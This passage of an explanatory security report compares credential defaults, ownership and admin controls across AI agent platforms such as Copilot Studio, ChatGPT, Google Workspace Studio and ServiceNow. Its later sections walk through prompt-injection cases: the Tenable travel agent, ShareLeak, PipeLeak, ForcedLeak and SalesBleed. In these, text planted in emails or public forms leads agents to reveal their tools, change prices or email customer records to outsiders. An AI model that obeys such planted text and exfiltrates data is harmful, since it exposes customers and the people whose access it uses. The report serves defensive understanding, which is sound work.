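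### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

Microsoft's warning about entry points comes from a list of ten common misconfigurations that its security researchers published in February 2026. Five are relevant to this section: agents shared with a whole organization or other broad groups, agents that require no sign-in, agents that use maker credentials, dormant agents and connections, and agents without an active owner. The others are risky web requests, email tools that could send data to outsiders, passwords or keys written into an agent, agents without instructions, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to other software.

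According to Microsoft, people share agents broadly because it is fast and easy, and because companies often lack controls on sharing. Users who don't know what an agent is for may then trigger a sensitive action by accident. Microsoft says authentication may be missing for several reasons, including that makers turn it off for a test or consider it optional. An agent may work perfectly well even when it is shared too broadly and lacks authentication.

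Microsoft illustrates this with a help desk agent. A maker on the support team gives it simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information. The maker then decides the agent doesn't need authentication because it is "only" for internal use. Nobody reviews the agent, and the security team receives no alert.

Microsoft says that this agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations, so at least six, but doesn't say which. The description clearly includes two, the missing sign-in and the MCP tool. The missing sign-in also leaves the agent broadly exposed, and the database connection probably uses the maker's credentials because the agent has no signed-in user, which brings the count to four. The agent is a good example of how one decision can create several problems, but the total of six or more depends on details that Microsoft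 leaves out.

Microsoft also doesn't report how many agents or companies its researchers examined, or how many had each problem. It says that they "repeatedly" see these mistakes and that readers might be surprised how often agents like the help desk one exist. Its article also promotes Microsoft Defender, the security product it recommends for finding these agents. The article is good evidence that the mistakes occur in real companies, but not of which are most common.

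### Dormant agents and connections

Microsoft's search for dormant agents covers published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, drafts that nobody has changed for 30 days, unused actions, and inactive maker connections. A published agent remains available even if everyone has forgotten it, and a call to one of its tools may still run with the maker's permissions.

Removing a step from an automation doesn't necessarily remove the step's connection. In Power Automate, a connection that a flow no longer uses moves to a list called "Other connections" and stays there until an owner puts it back into the flow. A connection to customer records can therefore remain after a maker deletes the step that reads them, even though the maker might reasonably think it is gone.

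Microsoft's refresh tokens expire after 90 days by default, which provides some protection, but an agent that meets the 30-day test for dormancy can still have a working connection for about two more months. The expiry doesn't stop an agent that runs every week, and such an agent may also be missing from a list of dormant agents, even if nobody has read its reports for a year.

### When the maker leaves or changes jobs

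Microsoft calls an agent orphaned when its owner has left the organization or no longer has an active account. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* says a flow can fail if its connections belong to the departed person's account. Microsoft's February list warns that orphaned agents may keep running and accessing data.

When the maker's account is closed, an agent may lose or keep its access, depending on whether the closure also ends each stored connection. A connection that relies on the company's central login should stop working once an administrator disables the account and revokes its tokens. A connection to an outside service where the maker had a separate account may keep working. An agent with several connections could therefore lose access to company email but keep access to a supplier's database.

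A failed connection is safer than a working one that everyone has forgotten, but colleagues who depend on the agent will want it repaired. If a Power Automate flow has another owner, it keeps running, and Microsoft tells that owner to update the credentials for any steps that fail. If that owner signs in with their own account, the agent inherits their permissions instead of the maker's. Suppose the maker in the invented example leaves, and a manager who can read 60 sites, including the colleagues' 6, reconnects the agent this way. The excess rises from 34 sites per colleague to 54, or from 17,000 combinations of colleague and site to 27,000, although the agent does the same job.

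Managers often take over ownerless agents. Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* announces that administrators can reassign these agents to managers in bulk. The new owner also receives the files that the previous owner uploaded to the agent, according to Microsoft's *Agent Ownership Reassignment* (2025). Reassignment makes someone responsible for the agent, but that person still has to check which accounts it uses.

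Other platforms handle departures differently. Flows in Google Workspace Studio run under their owner's identity, and Google says that when an administrator turns off Workspace Studio for someone, that person's active flows stop immediately. Colleagues own their copies, so those should keep running. OpenAI says that a removed member's projects and custom assistants in ChatGPT pass to an owner of the company's workspace. Its guide to workspace agents doesn't cover what happens to an agent's connections when the agent's owner leaves.

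A maker's job change within the company is harder to notice, because the account stays active and the agent keeps working. Suppose the maker moves to the finance department, keeps access to the original 40 sites and gains access to 10 finance sites that none of the colleagues who use the agent can read. Those colleagues can now read the 10 sites through the agent, which adds 5,000 combinations of user and site. If an administrator removes the maker's old permissions, the agent can no longer answer the questions it was built for but may still answer questions about finance.

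In its notes for a feature that assigns new owners, Microsoft counts an agent as orphaned if its owner changes roles. But the search in Microsoft's February list looks for owners whose accounts are disabled, and its script for finding orphaned flows checks whether at least one owner is still in the company's directory. Neither would find a maker who had moved to finance. To find agents like this maker's, a company would have to compare its list of makers with its personnel records to see who had changed roles, then check which of those makers' agents still use their accounts.

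## Platform defaults and the settings that override them

Makers who have never thought about credentials may well keep whatever setting the platform starts with, so one default can shape many agents. But "default" can refer either to what a platform preselects, meaning the option that applies until someone changes it, or to what it permits, meaning the options makers can choose without an administrator's help. When the support worker connects a customer database in Copilot Studio, the platform preselects end-user credentials but also permits maker credentials. Someone could reasonably call that default strict in the first sense or loose in the second.

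### Four platforms compared

The table compares Copilot Studio, ChatGPT and Google Workspace Studio with AI Agent Studio, the agent-building tool from ServiceNow.

| Platform | Preselected account | Can colleagues run the agent on the maker's account? | Who may publish, share or run it | What administrators can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | The end user's for connectors and flows, the maker's for some other parts | Yes, unless an administrator prevents it | Makers can publish and share, within any limits on sharing | Maker credentials, event triggers, connectors, whole agents |
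| ChatGPT workspace agents | The maker chooses for each app | Yes, if the maker's role permits it | Members whose role permits publishing | Building, publishing, agent-owned connections, apps, actions |
| Google Workspace Studio | The flow owner's | No, because colleagues run their own copies | Makers can share copies if administrators let them | Access to Google data, particular steps, single flows |
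| ServiceNow AI Agent Studio | That of whoever or whatever starts the agent | No, but they can run it on a dedicated account | People with the roles on the agent's access list can run it | Use by anyone without a listed role |

Google's default doesn't let one employee use another's account, though it may look like the loosest of the four. Google gives each new flow the same access to company data as the employee who created it, so the flow can read, change and share that employee's files and email. A colleague who receives the flow runs a copy with their own access.

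Administrators can reverse this Google default for the whole organization or for one unit, such as a department. Google warns that most flows will then stop running, so the setting is closer to a ban than a limit. Administrators can instead remove particular steps from the menu or stop Google's AI steps from searching company content or the public web. They can also pause a single flow, which ends any run in progress. However, Google says the page for managing single flows lists only new flows created by approved testers, so administrators can't use it to review flows that employees built earlier.

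### ServiceNow's dynamic user and AI user

ServiceNow lets makers choose between two identities for an agent, neither of which is automatically the maker's own. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), the default is the "dynamic user", the identity of whoever starts the agent.

The alternative is an "AI user", a dedicated account whose roles stay the same whoever starts the agent. If no suitable account exists, someone must first create one in the company's user table. ServiceNow recommends the dynamic user unless there is a specific need for something else, such as a task that requires more privileges than the person asking has and would therefore need a suitably privileged AI user. With an AI user, the agent no longer runs under the maker's account, but colleagues still gain access beyond their own, which is (A∩S∩T) minus U in the earlier notation.

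A separate access list determines which roles a person needs to start each agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is running. When a workflow calls an agent, ServiceNow checks the agent's access list against the identity that the workflow ran as. Suppose an employee with no personnel role starts a workflow that runs as an AI user with that role. If the workflow then calls an agent whose access list admits only people with the personnel role, the AI user passes the check and the agent runs.

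If the agent in this example has the default setting, "dynamic user", it also takes on the AI user's identity, because the workflow started it. "Dynamic user" means the end user only when a person starts the agent directly. ServiceNow can narrow the roles of a dynamic user, but not those of an AI user. An administrator who checks only the last agent in the chain would see the safer default and could easily miss the privileged account further up.

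### Who may publish an agent

In a company that keeps Copilot Studio's standard settings, anyone with a Power Apps license can create an agent without a formal review, according to *Securing Copilot Studio*, a guide by the security vendor Pluto Security. A new agent is initially shared with no one, but its maker can later share it with the entire organization. Each agent belongs to an environment, a container for agents, apps and data that follow common rules. If the environment is "managed", Microsoft lets administrators cap the number of people an agent can be shared with.

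The limits also depend on which version of the tool the maker uses. Copilot Studio lite, a simpler version, has its own control over who can send the whole organization a link to an agent. By default, all users can do so, according to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*. Administrators can instead allow nobody, or only approved people and groups. A company that limits sharing in managed environments would therefore need to check the lite version separately.

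OpenAI links publishing to identity more directly. It turned workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, so an administrator had to enable them before anyone could build one. OpenAI then divides use into separate permissions that administrators assign by role:

- browsing and running agents;
- creating, editing and duplicating them;
- publishing them to the company's directory;
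- publishing agents with agent-owned connections, which colleagues use without signing in themselves.

A company could give all its support staff permission to publish but let only two trained people publish agents with agent-owned connections. Our support worker could still build the agent and publish it with end-user accounts. To let colleagues use a shared account, the worker would have to ask one of those two people to publish it. This would bring back some of the review that low-code tools had removed, but only for agents that give users someone else's access.

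The permission covers both personal accounts and shared ones, so an administrator who grants it to let makers use service accounts, as OpenAI recommends, also lets them use their own accounts. OpenAI therefore tells administrators to reserve it for people who understand the risk and to audit agents regularly. They can audit agents through an interface that exports every agent's full configuration, according to OpenAI's security overview.

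OpenAI also defines ordinary publishing as adding an agent to the company's directory, but makers can also share agents by link or with a group. An administrator who relies on the publishing permissions should therefore test whether they block those other ways of sharing. Regardless of how an agent is shared, administrators can disable an app or some of its actions. They can also restrict the values that an action accepts throughout the company, such as by allowing agents to send email only to company addresses, and they can unpublish or delete an agent after its release.

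### Does Copilot Studio default to the maker's account?

Microsoft appears to contradict itself about whose credentials an agent's tools use by default. In their February 2026 list of misconfigurations, Microsoft's researchers write that makers may leave an agent on the maker's credentials because this is "the default setting of certain tools". A few lines later, they write that Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default.

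Security vendors describe the default differently again. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, examined Copilot Studio's internals and concludes in *Inside Copilot Studio* that the platform "often selects" maker credentials when someone sets up a tool. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says without that qualification that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials for a tool's connection, so an agent typically acts with its maker's access. Obsidian Security, another vendor, also calls the maker's identity the default for connectors, and attributes this to makers wanting agents to work immediately, without every user having to sign in.

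Much of the disagreement disappears once the parts of an agent are separated and dated.

| Part of the agent | Date of the evidence | Preselected account | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Automate flow | Before a change in 2024 | The account built into the flow | None |
| Connector or flow | Current documentation | The end user's | The maker's |
| Computer use | April 2026 documentation | The maker's | The end user's |
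| Event trigger | Current documentation | The maker's | None |

Some of the claims may describe the oldest of these arrangements. According to Microsoft's archived release plan, a flow inside an agent could once use only the connections embedded in it, which the flow's owner had to share and manage. A change in 2024 let makers ask users to supply their own connections instead. The statement that Copilot Studio flows run on someone else's account was correct before that change but is now out of date.

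Microsoft states that connectors and flows use end-user credentials by default and that makers who change this receive a warning. One practitioner's experience is consistent with that default. In November 2025, a blogger at It Ain't Boring added a test tool through MCP and couldn't get it to work because the "Credentials to use" setting, which the blogger hadn't noticed, was on end-user credentials. The blogger doesn't say outright that Copilot Studio had preselected this option, but that is the most likely explanation.

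The default is different for computer use, a tool that lets an agent operate a Windows computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard so it can work with programs that have no connector. Microsoft lists maker credentials as the default and describes them as suitable for agents that run on their own, which it also considers the best use of the tool. Microsoft wrote that page while the tool was in preview, so the default may have changed with the general release, which Microsoft's release plan dates to May 7, 2026. An undated guide from Pluto Security lists the same default.

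This exception matters because a connector offers a fixed set of operations, while computer use can attempt almost anything a person could do at the same machine. Unless the maker restricts it, that includes operating any website or application there. In the earlier notation, T becomes so large that it hardly limits the agent, so what the agent can do depends mostly on the maker's account on that computer. Microsoft warns makers that anyone who uses a shared agent with this setting "can act with the original author's access" on the machine.

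Changing computer use to end-user credentials may not remove all of the maker's access. The setting controls who signs in to the computer, but makers can separately save usernames and passwords for the websites and programs that the agent opens there. An end user could sign in to the computer as themselves and still have the agent sign in to a supplier's website with the maker's password.

Event triggers can authenticate only with the maker's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. If the agent is to run on its own, every tool that needs a sign-in must also use the maker's credentials. When the support worker's agent answers customers' email automatically, its database connector must use the worker's account, even though Copilot Studio preselects end-user credentials for connectors.

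Microsoft is therefore right about connectors and flows but wrong to extend the statement to every tool. Its researchers probably meant computer use and triggers when they wrote "certain tools", though they don't name any. Maxwell-Stewart's unqualified version is wrong for ordinary connectors, assuming the product matches its documentation. BeyondTrust's "often" could be right, but the company illustrates it with a screenshot of a single connection. It doesn't list the tools it tested or date its tests, so readers can't check how often Copilot Studio preselects the maker.

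Maxwell-Stewart has a stronger case about what Copilot Studio permits. The interview describes the controls that would contain an over-privileged agent as "all opt-in", including limits on which connectors an agent can combine and approval for new environments. Microsoft's documentation supports this for credentials, because it shows that both maker and end-user credentials are enabled by default. Makers can therefore let other people use an agent with the maker's own access until an administrator restricts this.

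A strict default also has limited effect when the strict option doesn't work. It Ain't Boring describes an agent that kept asking for a connection, even though the blogger could see a working one and tried several times to verify it. Switching to maker credentials fixed the problem. Duffy made the same change to lend an account to colleagues who had no access to ServiceNow. The blogger only wanted a test to succeed, but both agents ended up using their makers' accounts.

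Where an agent appears can also lead makers to use their own credentials. Microsoft lists several channels where tools can't ask users to sign in, including mobile apps and the demonstration website that Copilot Studio provides for testing. A maker who wants a tool to work there has to supply the credentials. For these reasons, many agents plausibly use maker credentials even though user credentials are preselected for connectors. Neither Microsoft nor BeyondTrust gives a count of agents by credential type that would confirm this.

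### Warnings before publication

Copilot Studio scans an agent before its maker publishes it. According to Microsoft, the scan warns makers who have changed a default setting by removing the sign-in requirement, choosing maker credentials for a connector or flow, or sharing the agent with everyone in the organization. Microsoft's researchers say the credentials warning ensures that makers choose maker credentials deliberately and know the risks.

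That seems too optimistic. The warning gives makers a chance to read about the risk, but it can't ensure that they know what their accounts can open, and it doesn't involve the people responsible for the data. It is also unlikely to deter a maker like Duffy, who chose maker credentials on purpose. The warning is probably most useful to someone who switched to maker credentials during a test and forgot to switch back.

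Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that agents with event triggers always produce a warning because triggers always use the maker's account. Makers see this warning about the author's credentials whether their agent posts the canteen menu each morning or reads the payroll database. They can't choose a safer account for the trigger. They can only publish, give up on the trigger or reduce what the agent can reach, so they may soon start clicking through the warning.

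Microsoft describes the scan as warning makers who alter a secure default. This leaves a gap for computer use, because a maker who accepts the tool's preselected credentials hasn't altered anything. The tool's configuration page has its own warning about sharing, but makers could still miss it if they set up the tool for themselves and decide to share the agent months later.

Microsoft has planned to move more of these checks earlier. An August roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) described "Agent Readiness", an indicator that would stay visible while someone builds an agent and show anything risky or forbidden. It would also gray out blocked features and give the reason. That could save the support worker from spending an afternoon on an agent that can't be published under company policy. But makers could still dismiss a message about a setting their company permits, as they can now.

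### The switch against maker credentials

An administrator can override makers' choices with Microsoft's "Control maker credential options" setting. The administrator can allow end-user credentials, maker credentials or both, for one environment or a group of environments. If the administrator allows only end-user credentials, makers can no longer choose their own accounts for tools. This restriction covers connectors, built-in actions and flows, and Microsoft says it also blocks other stored credentials, such as API keys.

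The switch applies to existing agents as well as new ones, and it may take only about a minute to spread. In the earlier example of an agent shared with 500 colleagues, it would reduce the excess from 17,000 combinations of colleague and site to zero, without anyone having to find the agent, contact its maker or edit its tools.

The same speed can disrupt people's work. Those 500 colleagues may each have to sign in to every service the agent uses the next time they talk to it. With three services, that could mean 1,500 sign-ins, though Microsoft says the agent may reuse an existing sign-in, such as one for Teams. After signing in, colleagues lose access to the 34 sites they could read only through the agent. Some may depend on those sites for legitimate work, and the administrator may not find out until they complain.

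Unattended agents fail because nobody is there to sign in. The support worker's agent would stop answering customers' email at night, although it could still help colleagues who chat with it during the day. The switch effectively bans unattended agents in that environment.

Administrators can anticipate some of this with two ready-made searches in Microsoft's February list, one for published agents that use maker credentials and one for MCP tools that use them. The results would show which agents would change, and administrators could then ask the makers which of those run unattended. Microsoft recommends preparing makers and users before turning on the switch.

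The switch also prohibits some harmless uses. In its advice on authentication, Microsoft recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk tasks, such as finding a support team's phone number or getting a weather forecast, and the user's own credentials when only certain people should see the data. The switch applies to the type of credential, regardless of what data it gives access to, so a weather tool would lose its stored key along with a tool that reads payroll.

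Using separate environments is a rough solution. An administrator could require end-user credentials in environments where people share agents that reach internal systems, as Microsoft recommends, and allow maker credentials in another environment reserved for approved unattended agents. The two kinds of environment could not belong to the same group, because a group's setting overrides its members' settings. The arrangement also depends on makers building each agent in the right environment, and a maker whose overnight agent fails in the stricter one has an obvious reason to rebuild it in the more permissive one.

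Microsoft has planned a feature that would reduce the switch's main drawback. Each user of a shared agent would provide their own credentials for its triggers, so an event could start the agent under that user's identity. cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduces a notice scheduling general availability for June 2, 2025. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists the feature for 2026, but Microsoft's own list for April to September 2026 omits it. According to Microsoft's documentation, triggers can still use only the maker's account.

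Even if the feature arrives, it will suit some agents better than others. An agent that sorts employees' mail could run separately under each employee's identity. An agent that answers customers' mail has no obvious user to act for, so it would still need to use the maker's account, another employee's account or its own.

### Two release dates that kept moving

Microsoft has been slow to finish the switch. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of "enforced end-user authentication", which appears to be the same control. In a later notice to customers, republished by the IT company itelio, Microsoft moved the preview to early August and promised general availability that fall. The preview began on September 3, 2025, according to Microsoft's release plan.

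Microsoft then changed the general availability date several times. A Microsoft notice in Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* gave September 19, 2025, and another, which itelio also republished, gave October 30, 2025. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) still listed the feature as in development, with general availability planned for August. A further notice on itelio gave the date as August 25, 2026, and confirmed that the block would be off by default.

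The August date was only a plan, and Microsoft had missed earlier ones, so on its own it is weak evidence that the final release happened on time. However, Microsoft's instructions describe the switch as something administrators can use, and it had been in preview for almost a year by then. A company that wants to rely on the switch should check that it appears in its own administration page and test it in a small environment before changing one that hundreds of people use.

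The July 2026 roadmap also included the check for credential oversharing, which would prevent people from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. Microsoft planned a public preview on July 24, 2026, according to a notice on itelio, and general availability in September. The check would run when makers design, publish or share an agent. As with the switch, these are planned dates and don't confirm a release.

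The switch prohibits maker credentials for every agent in an environment, including one that only its maker uses. The oversharing check is meant to let makers build and test with their own accounts and to stop them when they try to give other people that access. For example, the switch would break an agent that summarizes its maker's calendar each morning, but the check should allow it because it gives no one else access to the calendar.

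The check's strictness will depend on which identities it treats as unsafe. Microsoft's notice refers to maker or system credentials "not intended for reuse", which suggests that the check may allow some shared accounts. If it can recognize an administrator-approved service account, it could block the support worker's personal account and still let colleagues share an agent. If it can't, companies would have to choose between useful shared agents and the protection.

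### Would strict settings push employees to other tools?

A common objection to strict settings is that employees who can't build what they need will build it somewhere else, which is less safe than allowing it in the approved tool. A company that blocks maker credentials in Copilot Studio can still see the agents that remain there. But if the support worker moves the email agent to an outside service on a private subscription, the company may lose its logs, its limits on sharing and its ability to shut the agent down.

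The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In a press release that MEA Tech Watch (2026) published, BeyondTrust says that most enterprises run "shadow" AI agents with privileged access that their security teams can't see. The company was launching a product to find such agents. More importantly, the finding is about how many companies have hidden agents, not why employees built them, so it can't show that strict rules were the cause.

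BeyondTrust's own researcher gives nearly the opposite explanation for Copilot Studio. In the TechNadu interview, Maxwell-Stewart says that shadow agents spread because companies leave environments unmanaged and rarely require approval to create one. Employees in those companies can build agents that nobody oversees without leaving the approved platform. This is one vendor researcher's judgment, without figures, but it shows that permissive settings can also produce hidden agents.

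The objection is also stronger against some restrictions than others. Google's block on data access stops most flows, so an employee who still wants an automation has little reason to stay with the approved tool. ServiceNow's dynamic user is much less restrictive, because an employee can still build an agent and share it with colleagues who already have access to the data. Microsoft's switch falls between the two, because it leaves agents that people chat with mostly usable but makes unattended agents unworkable.

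Microsoft described its proposed compromise, a "green zone", in 2025. The platform automatically sends makers to personal environments where they can experiment within administrators' rules for connectors, sharing and authentication types. A release process then certifies finished agents and moves them to an environment that more people can use. Microsoft gives no evidence that this keeps employees from using other tools, but the green zone does address the reason they might switch, since the support worker could build and test the email agent on the first day without asking anyone.

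The compromise also restricts maker credentials where they would give other people extra access. An agent that only its maker can use gives no colleague the maker's permissions, so a company can allow maker credentials in personal environments if it blocks sharing there. Once an agent moves to a shared environment, it should normally use end-user credentials, or a dedicated account if it must run unattended. Approval for that account has to be quick enough that people will apply for it, because the objection about unapproved tools becomes much more convincing if the support worker has to wait three months.

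## How prompt injection reaches inherited access

Approval rules and sharing limits determine which employees can use an agent. Prompt injection can give people outside those limits some of the agent's access. For example, a stranger may get a support worker's agent to act with the worker's account by emailing instructions to the support address.

### From a stranger's email to a customer's record

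The attack begins when text from someone untrusted enters the agent's input. The model treats part of that text as an instruction and calls a tool to carry it out. The system behind the tool checks the stored credential sent with the call, finds it valid and executes the request.

The attacker can use the agent's access without stealing a password or breaking into the database. The database runs its usual checks on the agent's request, but those checks can't distinguish a request that began with the worker's instructions from one that began with a sentence in a customer's email. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's profile of the product, also lists web chat, Teams, SharePoint forms and outside messaging services as entry points.

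Injected text can make an agent attempt an action, but the action succeeds only if the agent's effective access allows it. In the earlier table of permissions, the support worker's account, the scopes and the tools all allow the agent to read refund histories, so a malicious email could make the agent retrieve one. The email couldn't make it issue a refund, because the token lacks the scope. Nor could it make the agent read complaints about staff, because the agent has no tool for that, or drivers' schedules, because the support worker isn't allowed to see them. A more persuasive email wouldn't help, because the language model doesn't control those three limits.

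To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to receive it. Naor Paz, chief executive of the security company Capsule Security, says an agent is exploitable when it can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), most agents in real use meet all three conditions, because the combination makes them useful. The support worker's agent meets them because it reads customers' records, takes in strangers' emails, and replies to them.

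In 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity attacked a similar agent, a replica they had built of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey made in Copilot Studio. They sent it an email containing an injection. The agent replied with customer data from Salesforce, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticizes McKinsey's decision to let any incoming email trigger the agent. The researchers attacked only their own copy, so the demonstration doesn't show that McKinsey lost any data.

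### Tenable's travel agent

In December 2025, the security company Tenable published *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, which describes a test of a travel agent that the company's researchers had built in Copilot Studio. Customers could use the agent to book a trip, get a summary and change a reservation. The researchers kept the reservations in a SharePoint file, which they filled with invented names and credit card details. They also gave the agent restrictive instructions.

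At first the agent wouldn't reveal which tools it had. When the researchers rephrased the question as a known type of prompt injection, the agent listed all of its actions with descriptions. The researchers then obtained other customers' card details and a free trip.

The agent revealed card details because nothing connected a reservation to the customer who had made it. Tenable had chosen an action that retrieves one reservation so that each customer would see only one at a time, but the agent could call it repeatedly. When the researchers asked for several reservations by number in one message, the agent retrieved them all and displayed the card details for each. Tenable stresses that this took no trick. Anyone who guessed a number could see the record, and an honest customer who mistyped one might have seen it too.

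The researchers did use an injection to get the free trip, by having the agent reduce the price from $1,000 to $0. The agent had permission to update reservations so that customers could change their dates or number of guests, but that permission also let it change the price.

Tenable doesn't say whose credentials the agent used. A real travel company's customers would have no accounts in its SharePoint, so end-user credentials wouldn't work. The company would have to supply an account, probably the maker's or a shared one. Tenable's article includes no response from Microsoft. All five of its recommendations, such as limiting which fields an agent can update, are for companies that use Copilot Studio.

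Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, designed both the agent and the attack in this test. It doesn't name the language model or say how many attempts failed. The test shows that an agent with this design can leak records and change prices, but not how many real agents have the same design.

### Why instructions are not an access control

A system applies an access control to every request, however the request is worded. If SharePoint doesn't allow an account to open a file, rewording the request won't change that. The travel agent's instructions gave no such guarantee, since the agent withheld its list of tools when asked one question but provided it when asked another.

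The model receives the maker's instructions as text, just as it receives a customer's message. A maker can write "never reveal another customer's booking", but an attacker can add contradictory text to the same input.

Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a news report on Tenable's test, adds that attackers could bypass identity checks. Those checks probably existed only in the agent's instructions. If so, the agent asked customers to prove who they were, but no system enforced that requirement.

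Instructions can still keep an agent on its task when people use it honestly, and they may defeat a clumsy attack, as the travel agent's first response shows. But these successes can mislead makers, who usually test their agents with honest questions. If the support worker asks for the wrong customer's record during a test and the agent declines, the worker may wrongly conclude that the record is protected.

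Choosing an agent's tools limits what it can do, but the limit may be looser than the tools' names suggest. Tenable's action for getting one item limited each call to one item but didn't limit the number of calls in a conversation, and its update action could change any field in a reservation. A maker who wants to know what T contains therefore has to consider repeated calls and unusual inputs, which is a lot to ask of someone who chose a low-code tool to avoid programming.

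Restricting one route to the data may leave another open. Capsule told VentureBeat about a coding agent whose guardrail restricted which files it could access, on a platform Capsule declined to name. The agent found another path to the same data. A permission on the data itself would have applied to both routes.

### ShareLeak in Copilot Studio

Capsule found a flaw in Copilot Studio on November 24, 2025, and named it ShareLeak. It affected agents that process submissions from SharePoint forms, which companies can use to collect inquiries from the public. Someone with no account at the company could put a prompt injection in an ordinary form field, such as comments.

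According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Copilot Studio joined the text from the form to the agent's instructions, and the model treated the attacker's text as legitimate system instructions. In Capsule's test, the agent then searched the SharePoint lists it was connected to and emailed customer data to an outside address through Outlook. An attacker could obtain data including names, addresses and phone numbers this way.

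During the test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but didn't stop the data from leaving. The software that watches for data leaks didn't react because the agent sent the email with an Outlook action it was authorized to use. The inherited connection therefore both supplied the data and made the theft look like ordinary work.

Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online says whose credentials the agent used, but the maker's seem most likely. VentureBeat says that SharePoint forms trigger the agents at risk, and Copilot Studio's event triggers can authenticate only with the maker's account. If the test agent worked this way, a stranger's comment could have made it retrieve any customer list that the maker could open through the agent's tools, and the agent would have sent the stolen data from the maker's mailbox.

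Microsoft confirmed the flaw on December 5, 2025, and deployed a fix on January 15, 2026. A week later it published an entry in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, an identifier assigned by Microsoft. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could use it over a network with no account and no action by a victim, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). Customers didn't have to install anything because Microsoft made the change on its own servers, where Copilot Studio runs.

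Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE identifier to a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. The record classifies the flaw as command injection (GCVE, 2026), an older category in which a program executes part of its input as a command. The comparison is reasonable, but prompt injection is harder to fix. In conventional software, a programmer can mark a customer's comment as data so that the program never executes it. Capsule's researchers say that agents have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

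### Did data still leave after Microsoft's fix?

Several reports say or imply that ShareLeak continued to work after the patch. VentureBeat's headline implies this by mentioning Microsoft's patch before the loss of data. Claw Times, a website about AI agents, says that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", and cites VentureBeat. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that data leaked "despite patches and safety mechanisms". An AI system generated that entry, which contains no evidence of its own.

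VentureBeat's article doesn't support this claim. It says that data left despite a warning from Microsoft's safety mechanisms during Capsule's testing, and it mentions no test after January 15. It also advises companies to search their records for signs of an attack between November 24 and January 15, which makes sense only if the patch ended the danger. (Companies should probably search earlier records too, since the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it.)

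The claim therefore seems to combine two separate events, the failed warning in 2025 and the patch in 2026. A STAR Labs (2026) database entry with figures from August lists an official fix for the flaw and links to no public exploit code. That doesn't prove the patch would stop an injection with different wording, but the published evidence shows a leak only before the fix.

### PipeLeak and two related attacks on Agentforce

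Capsule made ShareLeak and a second flaw, PipeLeak, public on April 15, 2026. PipeLeak affected Agentforce, a product for building agents that work with the customer records companies keep in Salesforce. Many companies have a public web form where potential customers, or "leads", can leave their details. Capsule put an injection in such a form. When an employee asked the agent to review the new lead, the agent followed the injected text, retrieved other leads' records and emailed them to an outside address.

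The employee saw no sign that data had left the company. Capsule also found no limit on how much data the agent could leak. Paz told VentureBeat that it "would just continue to leak all the CRM", meaning the whole customer database. One form submission could therefore expose far more than its own record.

Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online says whose credentials the Agentforce agent used. It could have used the account of the employee who started it or an account of its own. The outside attacker who filled in the form had no access to Salesforce, so either account would have given them new access.

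Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the exfiltration "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that if a human has to approve every operation, "it's not really an agent". Claw Times reports that after VentureBeat published its article, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required confirmation by default before agents send email. Claw Times is unreliable on Microsoft's patch, but here it quotes a company statement, and Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also reports that Salesforce patched the flaw.

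Capsule had commercial reasons to make both flaws sound serious, since it launched publicly and announced $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed them. But other companies have attacked Agentforce through the same kind of form. Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, which scored 9.4 for severity, in September 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*). Zenity disclosed SalesBleed a year later (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

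| Attack | Made public | How the text entered | How the data left | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Public lead form | Web addresses that Salesforce trusted | Enforced a list of trusted addresses and secured an expired one |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Public lead form | The agent's email tool | Fixed the scenario and required confirmation for email by default |
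| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Public lead form | A channel that evaded the filter on web addresses | Closed the gap in the filter on August 18, 2026 |

In all three cases, the text entered the same way, and Salesforce's main fixes concerned how the data left. Those fixes are worthwhile because an attacker who can't receive the data gains much less. However, they have to cover every channel an agent can use, including ones nobody has thought of yet. PipeLeak got around the fix for ForcedLeak by using email, and SalesBleed later defeated the fix itself, a filter on web addresses.

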